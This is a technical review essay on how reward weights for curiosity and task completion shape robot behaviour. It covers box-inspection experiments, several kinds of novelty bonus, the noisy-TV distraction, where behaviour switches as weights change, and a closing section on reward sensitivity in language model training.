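# Curiosity versus task completion in social robots: how reward weights produce different behaviours, and how far those behaviours can be predicted

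## The robot, the request and the reward

Social robots work among people and communicate with them. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (Akalin and Loutfi, 2021) treats a physical body and the ability to interact as essential to the definition. Such a robot usually has a job to do for somebody. Researchers have also proposed building curiosity into robots, usually as a reward for finding out something new, so that they keep learning about the places they work in. The two aims compete for the robot's time, and how the robot divides that time depends on a few numbers that a designer sets in advance.

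Walker, Weatherwax and colleagues (2020), in *Human Perceptions of a Curious Robot that Performs Off-Task Actions*, studied this competition in a single room with eight boxes around it. A user sits at a table with a laptop and asks the robot to check one box by its number. The robot is a Kuri, a small wheeled machine with a movable head and eyelids that blink. It nods, beeps, drives to the box, tilts its head down to look, and comes back to report, for example, that box 8 has five pans. Along the way it may look into boxes the user did not ask about. These are off-task actions, meaning they do not serve the user's current request. The task represents inventory work in a shop, a warehouse or a data centre. Walker and colleagues chose this setting because the robot only gathers information there, and curiosity is about gathering information.

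What a robot does unasked matters more as people supervise it less. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, describe home robots now in development for laundry, tidying and cooking while their users are away or busy. Their own subject is proactive help, which also means acting without instructions, but it has a different measure of success. Patel and Chernova score a proactive robot by the value it adds for the user and the effort it saves, compared with what would have happened without it. A curious robot looks into a box because the contents are unknown, and whether anybody will ever want to know them plays no part in its reward. (One detour can turn out to be both, if the user's next request happens to be for that box.)

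### The room as a decision problem

Walker and colleagues model the room as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical form for problems in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, here the robot's control program, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Everything the agent acts on is called its environment.

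The process has four parts. A state is one possible configuration of the world. Here it consists of which boxes the robot has already looked into, which box the user last asked for, and whether the robot is at the table or at a particular box. That makes 2⁸ × 8 × 9 = 18,432 states, few enough for a computer to go through one by one. "Markov" means that the state includes everything about the past that matters for what happens next. The actions are driving to a box or to the table, checking a box, and delivering information at the table. The transitions determine which state follows each action. In general they are probabilities, but Walker and colleagues made them deterministic, so the robot always reaches the box it drives to and always learns what is in a box it checks.

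The remaining part is the reward function, the rule that gives the agent a number for each action in each state. Theirs is a sum of three terms:

$$R(s,a) = R_{\text{int}}(s,a) + R_{\text{task}}(s,a) + R_{\text{step}}(s,a)$$

Here $s$ is the state and $a$ is the action. $R_{\text{int}}$ is the curiosity bonus, a positive constant $r_{\text{int}}$ that the robot receives whenever it checks a box whose contents it does not yet know. $R_{\text{task}}$ is the task reward, an amount $r_{\text{task}}$ that the robot receives once, when it delivers the requested information to the user. $R_{\text{step}}$ is the step penalty, a negative amount $r_{\text{step}}$ that the robot receives at every time step. The reward weights are the relative sizes of these three amounts.

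The subscript "int" is short for intrinsic. Psychologists call a motive intrinsic when people do something for its own sake and extrinsic when they do it for an outside return. The survey *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of two students with the same mathematics homework, one of whom does it out of interest and the other for the grade. In a robot, both kinds are numbers set by a designer, but a curiosity bonus depends on what the robot already knows, while a task reward depends on what the user asked for. "Intrinsic" also covers more than bonuses for information like the one in the box room. Akalin and Loutfi found that the most common intrinsic rewards in social robots are for keeping the robot's internal state in balance.

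The requested box also carries the bonus if the robot has not looked into it before, so doing the job can also satisfy a little curiosity. Each box yields its bonus only once, so a robot that starts out knowing nothing can collect $r_{\text{int}}$ at most eight times.

An agent aims for the largest return, which is the total reward over a whole course of action, rather than the largest reward available at each moment. For example, the task reward might be 10, the bonus 1 and the step cost 0.1 (these numbers are invented). Going straight to the requested box then takes four steps (drive there, check it, drive back, deliver), with rewards of −0.1, 0.9, −0.1 and 9.9, which gives a return of 10.6.

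Many models also apply a discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, the reward at the first step counts in full, the next at 0.9 of its size, the next at 0.81 and the delivery at 0.729. This lowers the return of the same trip to about 7.85. A later reward therefore adds less to the return, even where the step cost is zero. An episode is a course of action with a definite end, such as one trip that finishes with the report.

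A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and the best policy is the one with the highest return from every state. Walker and colleagues found it by value iteration. The method starts with a rough guess, usually zero, for the value of every state, meaning the best return that the agent can get from there. Then it goes through all the states again and again and replaces each value:

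$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \left[ R(s,a) + \gamma V(s') \right]$$

Here $s'$ is the state the action leads to, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor (1 means no discounting). After one pass, only states one action away from a reward reflect its value. Each later pass carries that value back by one more action, until the values stop changing. The best policy then takes the action with the largest bracketed value in each state.

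The robot does not learn by trial and error. Value iteration needs the transitions and the reward function in advance, and Walker and colleagues had both for the box room. This is unusual for the field. Most of the studies that Akalin and Loutfi reviewed use methods that work without a model of the environment, because people are hard to model. The behaviours that Walker and colleagues report are therefore the best ones under a given reward, and a robot that had to learn its policy might behave differently.

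### Four behaviours from one model

By changing the weights and then following the resulting policies through the room, Walker and colleagues obtained four behaviours.

| Behaviour | What the robot does | Condition on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Straight delivery | Checks the requested box and reports at once | $r_{\text{task}} > r_{\text{int}} \gg r_{\text{step}}$ |
| Few detours | Looks into a few other boxes before reporting | $r_{\text{task}} \approx r_{\text{int}}$, with a step cost that depends on the action |
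| More detours | Looks into more of the other boxes before reporting | The same, with a different balance between the gap separating the two rewards and the cost of the actions |
| All boxes first | Collects all the information in the room, then reports | $r_{\text{task}} < r_{\text{int}}$ |

(The step cost is a negative number, so the comparison with it in the top row only makes sense as a comparison of sizes.)

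The two middle rows need the extra condition because the model treats a drive between any two places as one action. With a flat step penalty, driving to the far corner of the room is penalised no more than driving to the next box. Every additional box then brings the same bonus for the same two steps, a drive and a check. If one such detour is worth the delay, so is the next, and the robot checks either all the boxes it wasn't asked about or none of them. Walker and colleagues therefore let the penalty depend on the action, for instance on how long it takes. Boxes near the robot's path then carry a smaller penalty than remote ones, so the best policy can include some and leave out others. A task reward far above the bonus still produces delivery without detours.

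Walker and colleagues state these inequalities without giving values for the three weights, a list of action costs or a discount factor. They describe the policy only as maximising expected reward "over a time horizon", whose length they leave open. This was enough for their purpose, which was to show people a range of plausible curious behaviours. Those people rated a robot that made detours as more curious and less competent than one that did not. Somebody who has to set the weights needs more detail. Suppose the task reward is 10 and the bonus is 8. Whether these are "approximately equal" depends on the action cost of a detour, and whether the inequalities select the stated behaviours at all depends on the discounting and on when the episode ends. A full specification has to include the reward function, the discount factor, the rule for when an episode ends, the length of a time step and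 the environment.

Walker and colleagues call the four behaviours "qualitatively distinct", a phrase that needs a definition before anyone can predict which behaviour will appear. Here, two behaviours are qualitatively distinct if the robot takes different actions, or takes them in a different order, and an onlooker would describe them in different words. Stopping at another box on the way to the requested one counts as a distinct behaviour, but driving to the requested box ten per cent faster does not. The studies included a rough version of this test, in which viewers described in a few words what the robot did after watching each video. In the pilot, most of them only narrated which box it checked.

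The requirement about onlookers greatly reduces the number of behaviours to distinguish. Counting only the order of checks, a robot can visit the requested box and any selection of the other seven in 95,901 different ways before it reports. Someone watching would use far fewer descriptions, such as that it went straight there or that it looked in a couple of others first. The four behaviours group the robot's actions at about that level of detail. Onlookers can also miss things. In one video the robot made an extra stop at a bin, and only 13 of 72 viewers mentioned the bin when they described what they had seen. A list of the robot's actions is therefore a safer record than people's descriptions, but the descriptions help show which differences on the list matter.

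### Curiosity on the job and curiosity in training

In the box room, the curiosity bonus applies while the robot serves the user, but this does not necessarily make the robot neglect the request. In *CHASE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a robot is told "Bring me the mug" but cannot see a mug. It ranks possible investigations, such as looking inside a drawer, by how far each should narrow down an open question about the task, plus the value of any new skill involved, minus the cost. Once it has established what it needs to proceed, it stops investigating and gets on with the task. Opening the drawer serves the request, whereas looking into the other seven boxes in the box room is off-task because they cannot contribute anything to a report on the requested one.

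Much of the research on curiosity bonuses has a different purpose, namely to help an agent learn in the first place. Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, trained agents on video games, some of which give points so rarely that random play almost never finds any. At each step their agent received the game's own reward plus a bonus for novelty:

$$r_t = r^e_t + \beta\, r^i_t$$

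The superscripts stand for extrinsic and intrinsic, and $\beta$ is the weight on the bonus. This has the same form as the reward in the box room. But as Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues point out, researchers typically train on the whole sum and then measure performance on the game reward alone. The bonus is meant to get the agent to places it would otherwise never reach, and it worked. Their algorithm was the first to score above zero in the game *Pitfall!* without demonstrations or hand-made features.

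A novelty bonus is hard to remove after training. The bonus in *Never Give Up* does not fade over time, so exploration becomes part of the values the agent learns, and the paper acknowledges that "it cannot be easily turned off". Its solution is to train a single network on a range of bonus weights, including zero, and to use the zero setting when only the score matters. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) argues more generally that adding a bonus changes the problem the agent is solving, and that a persistent bonus can pull the trained policy away from the best one for the task. The paper favours bonuses that shrink to zero as the agent learns about its environment.

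From that standpoint the box-checking robot has a fault, since its bonus draws it away from the task. Walker and colleagues are studying that effect. Their bonus does fade in a sense, because each box yields it only once, but it fades during the task. If the same robot is given eight new boxes, the full bonus is available again. A bonus that fades with familiarity therefore doesn't guarantee that a robot will keep to its task in an unfamiliar room.

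A robot that receives the curiosity bonus only during training may still behave curiously afterwards. In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to teach or to give exercise advice, and rewarded it after each turn for improving its estimate of what kind of user it was talking to. The model learned more about its users and adapted to them better than one trained without the bonus, though the users in these tests were simulated by language models. The model receives no bonus after training, but it still asks questions because training made them part of its policy. In this case the questions also help with the task, since advice that fits the user earns a higher task reward. A robot that its designer calls "curious" may therefore still receive the bonus at work, or may have received it only in training. Walker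 and colleagues also mention the possibility of letting the robot explore in its "downtime", when no request is waiting.

This matters to anyone who has to approve a reward before the robot has been near a user, because the description of a reward term is a poor guide to its effects. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, imagine a machine whose alarm may or may not ring one day. At the start, an agent can choose a mode that shows whether the alarm will ever ring, or a mode that keeps displaying random digits and colours. They proved that under one standard version of a reward for surprising observations, every best policy chooses the random display, whatever the discount factor between 0 and 1, even though such a reward sounds like a reward for learning. The proof concerns what the best policy does, which they treated separately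 from what a training run would find.

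## Choosing what the robot is curious about

Designers have to fix the terms of a reward before anyone can calculate which behaviour it produces, and they can define the curiosity bonus in more ways than any other term. Instead of giving a constant amount for each unknown box, a designer can reward rare sights, wrong predictions or improvement at predicting, and these bonuses would lead a robot to different places in the same room. A designer who only wants boxes checked could leave the bonus out, so including it needs a justification first.

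### Reasons for adding a bonus

Curiosity is usually added because the task reward comes too rarely to learn from, as in *Never Give Up*. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) placed an agent in a simulated maze of nine rooms, with a single reward for reaching the goal in the room furthest from the start. An agent trained on that reward alone didn't find the goal in any trial, so it had nothing to learn from. With a curiosity bonus added, agents typically learned to reach the goal every time. The box-checking robot doesn't have this difficulty because it plans from a complete model.

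Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a longer-term reason to explore. Exploration can teach an animal or a robot things that prove useful in many later situations, though the link is too long and uncertain to trace in advance. Barto compares it to basic research, which has practical value although nobody can predict which project will provide it. On this view, intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in how directly the rewarded behaviour leads to eventual success. A stock-checking robot might benefit a good deal from looking into the other seven boxes if it will take requests in that room for months, but very little if it leaves this afternoon.

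Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this into a definition. They separate the designer's score for an agent's whole life, which they call fitness, from the reward that the agent learns from. The optimal reward is then

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}\left[F(h_r)\right]$$

where $h_r$ is the history that the agent produces when it learns from reward $r$, $F$ is the fitness of that history, and the average runs over the environments the agent might meet. Nothing here requires the best reward to resemble the fitness.

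In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, a simulated agent lived on a six-by-six grid with two boxes in randomly chosen corners. Food escaped as soon as a box was fully open, so the agent had to open the box and eat on the next step. Its fitness was the number of times it ate. In one version, the boxes held no food for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. Singh and colleagues searched about 54,000 reward functions. The best one gave a hungry agent −0.05 on most steps but only −0.01 when a box was half open, so the agent had a reason to open boxes before they held food. Agents with this reward had learned to open boxes by the time food appeared, while agents whose reward depended only on whether they ate had to start learning then.

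The argument depends on the agent being limited in some way. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, varied how many steps ahead a simulated bird planned as it looked for worms. They added a reward bonus for actions the bird had not taken recently. At a planning depth of zero, the bird moved at random and no reward could help it. At a depth of eight or more, it could plan a route to the worm from anywhere, and the designer's own reward of 1 per worm was already the best. At depths in between, the bonus helped, in some cases as much as planning two more steps ahead would have. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that unlimited agents never gain from a separate reward.

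Value iteration on a correct model makes the box-checking robot an unlimited planner in its small room, so by this argument the bonus cannot make it better at serving the request. The bonus makes sense only if the designer values something the task reward leaves out, such as knowledge for later requests or the impression of curiosity that Walker and colleagues set out to study.

Even for a limited agent, the size of the extra reward matters a lot. In another experiment by Singh and colleagues, only eating counted towards fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Rewards could range from −1 to 1, and the best penalty for being thirsty was 0.04. Only a narrow band of penalties around that value did better than no penalty. Some rewards made avoiding thirst so valuable that the agents drank much more than they needed and ate too rarely. A robot that inspected boxes all day and seldom reported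 would be failing in the same way.

The extra reward doesn't have to be for curiosity, either. Sorg and colleagues built a world with a dark room in which the agent's sensor confused two locations. The best reward they found heavily penalised places where the agent's model predicted badly (a weight of −0.963) and gave a small bonus for rarely tried actions (0.047). The agent ate 0.0895 worms per step with this reward, compared with 0.0138 under the designer's own reward. Many curiosity bonuses reward bad predictions, which would have drawn this agent into the dark room. Both groups found their rewards by repeatedly simulating whole agent lifetimes, which someone with one physical robot can't do without a good simulator.

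### Six bonuses in one room

Suppose the box room also contains a television showing static and a person who likes to talk. The contents of the boxes stay the same and no request is waiting, so where the robot goes depends only on the bonus and a small penalty for moving.

The **fixed bonus** of Walker and colleagues gives $r^i = r_{\text{int}}$ for each unknown box, so the robot looks into each box once and then stops. It ignores the television and the person because the designer did not list them. Behaviour is easiest to predict with this bonus, but the designer must be able to list in advance everything worth finding out.

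A bonus based on **visit counts** needs no such list. A common form is

$$r^i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(o)+1}}$$

where $N(o)$ is how often the robot has already made observation $o$. The first look into a box earns 1, the second 0.71 and the hundredth 0.1, so the robot goes round the boxes again and again for less each time. Its behaviour at the television depends on what counts as the same observation. If every frame of static is a separate observation, almost none ever repeats, and the television earns the full bonus indefinitely. If "television on" is one observation, it goes stale like a box. The same choice decides whether each new sentence from the person is a novelty.

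*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) replaced exact counts with "pseudo-counts", calculated from how much a probability model's estimate for an observation changes after seeing it again. This lets similar images share a count, but the bonus can still favour noise. Viteri and colleagues applied such a bonus to their alarm machine, whose random display has only four possible readings. Over any scoring period of 64 steps or more, every best policy still chooses the random display over finding out whether the alarm will ring. This is because the informative mode leaves the display blank, and the blank reading soon has such a high count that it earns little bonus.

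The **prediction error** bonus is

$$r^i = \left\| f(s,a) - \phi(s') \right\|^2$$

where $f(s,a)$ is the forecast of a model that the robot trains as it goes, and $\phi(s')$ is a numerical summary of what it then observes. A box earns a reward until the model has learned its contents. Static never becomes predictable, so the error stays high and the robot ends up in front of the television. The person falls somewhere between the two. The model can learn that a greeting usually follows a greeting, but it will keep getting the next sentence wrong, and the robot will probably keep coming back.

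**Random network distillation** also uses an error, but a different one:

$$r^i = \left\| \hat f(s') - f(s') \right\|^2$$

Here $f$ is a neural network with fixed random weights, and $\hat f$ is a second network trained to copy its output on whatever the robot has seen. The copy is accurate for familiar sights and inaccurate for new ones. Since the target depends only on the present observation, the robot doesn't have to predict what happens next. A coin toss is unpredictable, but it soon stops earning a bonus because both faces are familiar. Television static would keep earning one for longer, since each frame is a new image, until the copy became accurate for static in general. A new visitor or an unfamiliar gesture would attract the robot again. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), which introduced the method, raises the objection that a powerful enough training procedure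 might copy the random network perfectly on every input. The bonus would then disappear before the robot had explored anything.

**Information gain** measures how far the robot's beliefs move:

$$r^i = \mathrm{KL}\left(p(\theta \mid D)\,\|\,p(\theta)\right)$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the unknown facts, $p(\theta)$ for the robot's beliefs before it receives the data $D$, and $p(\theta \mid D)$ for its beliefs afterwards. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If a box holds one of four equally likely things, looking inside gives 2 bits of information and looking again gives none. A robot that already knows that static is random learns nothing from the television. The person is now interesting as a source of information. If they truthfully tell the robot what is in box 3, it gains the same 2 bits as it would by driving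 there, and asking may take less effort.

Viteri and colleagues proved that information gain selects the informative mode of their alarm machine over every finite scoring period, and for every discount factor between 0 and 1. Small changes to the formula can undo this kind of result. For example, a robot might be uncertain about four independent yes-or-no facts, which leave sixteen equally likely possibilities, and be rewarded for the total absolute change in their probabilities. Learning one fact gives a reward of 1, and learning three in turn gives 3 before discounting, but learning all four at once gives only 1.875. In an example of this kind, Viteri and colleagues showed that the best policy learns three facts in turn and never learns the fourth, for any discount factor from 0.9 up to 1. An inventory robot with this reward might ignore a complete stock list to open three boxes. If it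 were rewarded for information gain instead, it would choose the list, which provides 4 bits compared with 3 from the boxes.

**Learning progress** is the drop in the robot's prediction error:

$$r^i = \mathbb{E}\left[\varepsilon_{\text{old}}\right] - \varepsilon_{\text{new}}$$

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, use the logarithm of the squared error for $\varepsilon$, and train a second network to estimate the error before the latest update. For static, the error is high both before and after the update, so the reward is close to zero. The robot gets some reward from the boxes while it is learning to predict them. It stays with the person while its predictions of them improve, and then moves on. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner demonstrated this pattern in 2007 with a robot dog that moved from one activity in its playground to the next as its learning slowed. Ady, Shariff and colleagues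 (2022), in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, count the dog among the breakthroughs inspired by research on human curiosity.

### How badly randomness distracts a robot

Burda and colleagues ran the television case as an experiment. They hadn't noticed the problem in video games, so they returned to the nine-room maze and added a television, along with an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically. In some long runs, though, the agent still came to reach the goal consistently, so the television was a severe delay and not always a permanent trap. (The agent in this test also received the task reward. Without it there would have been nothing to draw the agent away.)

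Since 2018 researchers have changed the signal in several ways. Some methods reward disagreement among several models, which shrinks once they have all learned that an outcome is random. A method called Curiosity-Critic, which *Learning to See through Action* (2026) describes, learns how much error to expect and rewards only departures from that level. Hou and colleagues compared seven signals in a simulation of a car in a valley, where one extra control freezes the car and replaces its readings with random numbers. They divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and measured how many the agent visited during training. Four of the seven show the pattern:

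| Bonus | Cells visited without noise | Cells visited with noise | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement among models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Prediction error, on features the agent can affect | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

The bottom row is the clearest result. Researchers introduced that version of prediction error partly to filter out irrelevant noise, by representing only what the agent's own actions influence, so the filter doesn't help when those actions produce the noise. The lead held by learning progress, Hou and colleagues' own method, is less certain. With only five runs per method and a wide spread between runs, 67.0% and 61.0% are hard to tell apart, and learning progress came fifth of the seven methods when there was no noise. In a storeroom with little noise of this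 kind, a robot using a noise-resistant signal may explore less than it would with another signal.

*Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2019) compared 14 intrinsic rewards on a much simpler problem than moving through rooms. At each step the agent chose one of several sources of numbers to sample, and a separate learner for each source estimated its average. Some sources were easy to predict, some drifted, and some were too noisy to learn. Simple rewards for the amount of learning, such as the change in a learner's estimate, worked well only if each learner was "introspective", meaning that it raised its own learning rate when progress was possible and lowered it when it was not.

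The reason lies in the learners' update rule:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\delta$$

The estimate $w$ changes by the learning rate $\alpha$ times the latest error $\delta$. On a noisy source the error never settles at zero, so with a fixed learning rate the estimate keeps changing. The agent keeps collecting a reward for "learning" and stays at the source, as it would at the television. If the learner reduces $\alpha$ towards zero, the reward shrinks too. The same reward formula can therefore produce a distracted agent or a sensible one, depending on how the learning rate is set. A specification with a learned bonus has to include this setting, which a full specification of the box room can leave out.

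### The first week and the tenth

Most of these bonuses shrink as the robot learns, while the task reward stays the same size. According to *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most methods also multiply the bonus by a fixed coefficient that researchers tune by hand, so nothing compensates for the shrinkage. In an invented example, delivering a report earns 10 and the first look into a box earns a count bonus of 12. The second look earns 8.5 and the hundredth 1.2. Under the inequalities of Walker and colleagues, this robot moves from the class that checks all the boxes first to the class that delivers straight away, although nobody has changed the weights.

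How fast the curiosity bonus shrinks depends on the signal. The fixed bonus drops to zero after one look, and a count bonus follows a schedule that is easy to calculate. Random network distillation has no such schedule. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out that its rate of decline depends on how the network happens to learn. Common engineering steps can change the rate further. Burda and colleagues divided their rewards by a running estimate of the spread of returns, to keep the scale steady during training. To the extent that this estimate falls along with the bonus, dividing by it offsets the decline, and the robot will settle more slowly than the raw formula suggests.

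A learning-progress bonus that has faded can also rise again. When Hou and colleagues trained an agent on the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the bonus faded gradually, then spiked after about 20 million steps as the agent entered a region it had never seen. A robot that has kept to its task for nine weeks might start exploring again in the tenth if somebody rearranges the shelves.

In one of Sorg and colleagues' foraging tasks, a simulated bird searched for worms that kept reappearing in new places and that it could see only when standing on them. The best reward put most of its weight on a bonus that grew with the time since the bird had last taken an action in a given place. The bird ate 0.0745 worms per step with this reward. With the designer's own reward, it ate almost none and did worse than a bird moving at random. For a robot exploring boxes that staff restock every night, a bonus that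 recovers with time therefore fits the job better than one that only shrinks.

Learned bonuses also make the robot's behaviour harder to calculate. In the box room, the bonus depends on which boxes the robot has checked, and the state records that. A prediction-error bonus depends on everything the robot's model has learned so far, which may be stored in millions of network weights. The 18,432 states do not include those weights, so they no longer determine the reward, and value iteration over them cannot predict the robot's behaviour.

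Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, followed behaviour over a whole course of training. Their simulated robot had two wheels and an arm, and it received commands such as touching the top of the yellow pillar. Six verbs, six colours and five shapes gave 180 possible commands. The robot trained on 60 of them, and the test was its success on the other 120. Its bonus was a form of information gain, at one of three levels:

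- no curiosity;
- curiosity about sight, touch and the position of the arm;
- curiosity about all of these and about a tutor's voice, which named whatever goal the robot had just achieved, whether or not it was the one commanded.

The success rate rose with each level of curiosity. After 60,000 rounds of training, it averaged 85.1% with full curiosity and 41% with none, across ten robots with different random seeds. But the robots without curiosity reached 80.8% when Tinker and colleagues trained them for twice as long, so in this task curiosity mainly made learning faster.

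Midway through training, the fully curious robots often played with the objects instead of following the command. By the end, under the same reward formula, they went to their goals quickly and accurately. Some of that change must come from greater skill and some from a shrinking curiosity bonus, but the experiment does not separate the two. The robots' behaviour halfway through training was a poor predictor of their final behaviour.

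### Novelty and questions

Ady and colleagues object that bonuses like these leave out much of what people mean by curiosity. Psychologists distinguish specific curiosity, the desire for a particular piece of information, from diversive curiosity, a search for stimulation or relief from boredom. Someone halfway through a detective story wants to know who did it, and another equally novel book would not satisfy them. Ady and colleagues list five properties of specific curiosity. It is directed at a particular thing that the learner knows it does not know. It stops when the learner finds out, and it can lapse when something else takes over. Curious learners also voluntarily expose themselves to situations that raise new questions, and their learning builds on itself over time. By that standard the box-checking robot is hardly curious, because all unknown boxes carry the same bonus and it simply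 prefers the ones that are easiest to reach.

One reply is that a bonus used in training does not have to resemble human curiosity, as long as it leads the agent to useful experience. Ady and colleagues acknowledge that existing methods have had clear successes. Some of the signals are also tied to a specific question. A reward for information gain about a stated unknown stops when the robot has the answer, and the mug-fetching robot of Wang and colleagues investigates only what it needs to know for its task. Onlookers may also see a robot as curious when it has no question to answer, since people in Walker and colleagues' studies rated a robot that took detours as more curious even though the detours were not meant to answer anything.

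The objection matters more to someone trying to predict the robot's behaviour. If the reward is tied to a question, the designer has specified what will end the exploration. With a general novelty bonus, the stopping point depends on how fast the robot learns and what else is in the room.

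## Finding the weights at which behaviour switches

The fixed bonus in the box room stays the same size until the robot checks a box, so a designer can work out its effects by hand. Most small changes to the weights leave the robot's behaviour exactly as it was, but a few change it completely.

### Straight lines and corners

Suppose each of the seven other boxes adds 4 steps to the trip and earns a bonus of 1. Direct delivery takes 6 steps, the task reward is 10, there is no discounting, and the episode ends when the robot delivers its report. If the step cost is $c$, written here as a positive number, a trip with $k$ extra boxes has the return

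$$G_k = 10 + k - (6 + 4k)\,c = (10 - 6c) + k\,(1 - 4c)$$

(This leaves out the bonus for the requested box, which the robot collects on every trip.) Each extra box therefore adds $1 - 4c$ to the return, so the robot does best to check all seven when $c$ is below 0.25 and none when it is above. At a step cost of 0.24 the robot checks all seven boxes and delivers its report 28 steps late. At 0.26 it goes straight there and back. At 0.24 the full tour earns 8.84 and direct delivery 8.56, and at 0.26 they earn 8.16 and 8.44, so the better plan leads by only 0.28 in both cases.

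For any one plan, the return is a straight line in the step cost $c$, and the line falls more steeply for a longer trip. The best return at a given step cost is the highest line at that point. The full tour has the highest line up to 0.25 and direct delivery has it after that, so the graph of the best return has a corner at 0.25. A change in the step cost that doesn't cross 0.25 changes the robot's return but not its plan.

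The same holds for any reward that is a weighted sum. The number of boxes checked, reports delivered and steps taken depends only on the policy, and the weights multiply those totals. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes the resulting upper edge as piecewise linear and convex, meaning it is made of straight pieces and never bends downwards. Each plan is therefore best over a single unbroken range of any one weight. For example, a robot that gives up its tour as the step penalty rises won't take it up again at a higher penalty.

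Every plan in this example earns the task reward, so the reward cancels when the plans are compared. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 would not make the report arrive any sooner. The robot's choice depends on the ratio of the bonus to the step cost, and its behaviour switches when that ratio is 4. With a step cost of 0.1, these weights meet the condition that Walker and colleagues give for straight delivery (a task reward above the bonus, and a bonus far above the step cost), yet under this specification the robot checks every box. With discounting, the task reward would affect the choice, because each detour would reduce its value.

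The jump is this large because all seven detours are the same length and so have the same switching point. Suppose instead that the nearest box adds 1 step, the next 2, and so on up to 7. The full tour still takes 28 extra steps, but the robot now skips one more box at each switching point.

| Step cost | Seven detours of 4 steps | Detours of 1 to 7 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7 boxes, 28 steps late | 7 boxes, 28 steps late |
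| 0.18 | 7 boxes, 28 steps late | 5 boxes, 15 steps late |
| 0.24 | 7 boxes, 28 steps late | 4 boxes, 10 steps late |
| 0.26 | No boxes, on time | 3 boxes, 6 steps late |
| 0.40 | No boxes, on time | 2 boxes, 3 steps late |
| 1.10 | No boxes, on time | No boxes, on time |

The right-hand column still has jumps, but the one at 0.25 delays the user by 4 steps, compared with 28 in the other room. The reward weights are identical in both columns, so nobody could predict from the reward alone how the robot would behave.

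### The policy cliff

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proved general versions of both halves of this example: values change smoothly with the reward, and actions need not. The proofs use $Q^*(s,a)$, the best return an agent can get after taking action $a$ in state $s$, which is the quantity in brackets in value iteration. For two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ with the same discount factor,

$$\max_{s,a}\left|Q^*_1(s,a) - Q^*_2(s,a)\right| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{s,a}\left|R_1(s,a) - R_2(s,a)\right|$$

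If no reward changes by more than 0.001, each step changes the return by at most 0.001, and with discounting these changes add up to at most $0.001/(1-\gamma)$, which is 0.1 for a discount factor of 0.99. This limit makes the return a Lipschitz continuous function of the rewards, with constant $1/(1-\gamma)$. The box example has no discounting, so the length of the longest trip sets the limit instead. Changing the step penalty by 0.02 changes the return of a 34-step trip by at most 0.68.

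For the actions, Xu starts from a reward under which two actions tie for best in some state. The proof adds a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ to the value of the second action in that state, leaves the other tied actions alone, and then works backwards to the reward that would produce those values:

$$R_\varepsilon(s,a) = Q_\varepsilon(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q_\varepsilon(s',a')\right]$$

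This reward differs from the original by at most $\varepsilon(1+\gamma)$ anywhere, but the second action is now the only best one. An agent that chose the first action at the tie has to switch, however small $\varepsilon$ is. If the agent instead chose evenly between two tied actions, its probability of choosing the second jumps from 1/2 to 1. Where the best action is unique, and stays unique under slightly different rewards, the policy changes continuously, which for a robot with a finite list of actions means it doesn't change at all.

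The proof uses a change in the reward chosen to break the tie, so it doesn't show that most changes cause jumps, or that ties between very different behaviours are common. In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders*, Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu (2024) describe the relation as usually continuous in pieces, with abrupt changes at only a few places. This is an observation from practice, which is weaker than a proof, but it fits the box room. For step costs from 0 to 1, the room with equal detours has one switching point and the room with unequal detours has seven, the last at exactly 1.

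### Language models with several rewards

Xu's main concern is language models, which developers often train on several rewards at once, such as one for safety and one for general quality. Xu assumes that the model in effect maximises a blend of them:

$$R_{\text{eff}}(s,a) = \sum_k w_k(s)\,R_k(s,a)$$

Here the state $s$ is the text so far and the action $a$ is the next piece of text. The weights $w_k$ can depend on the text, but the theory holds them fixed while the rewards change. Under that assumption, the same proof holds, and a tiny change to the rewards can switch the model from one way of answering to another.

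The paper includes an experiment with a 72-billion-parameter model that handles text and images. The training prompts concerned safety, human values or general matters, and a separate network, called a reward model, scored the answers for each class. Two training runs differed only by a slight change to the safety reward model, but the resulting models scored very differently on safety and human-value tests outside the training data. Performance also changed a lot in a third run, which kept the original rewards but left out about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal.

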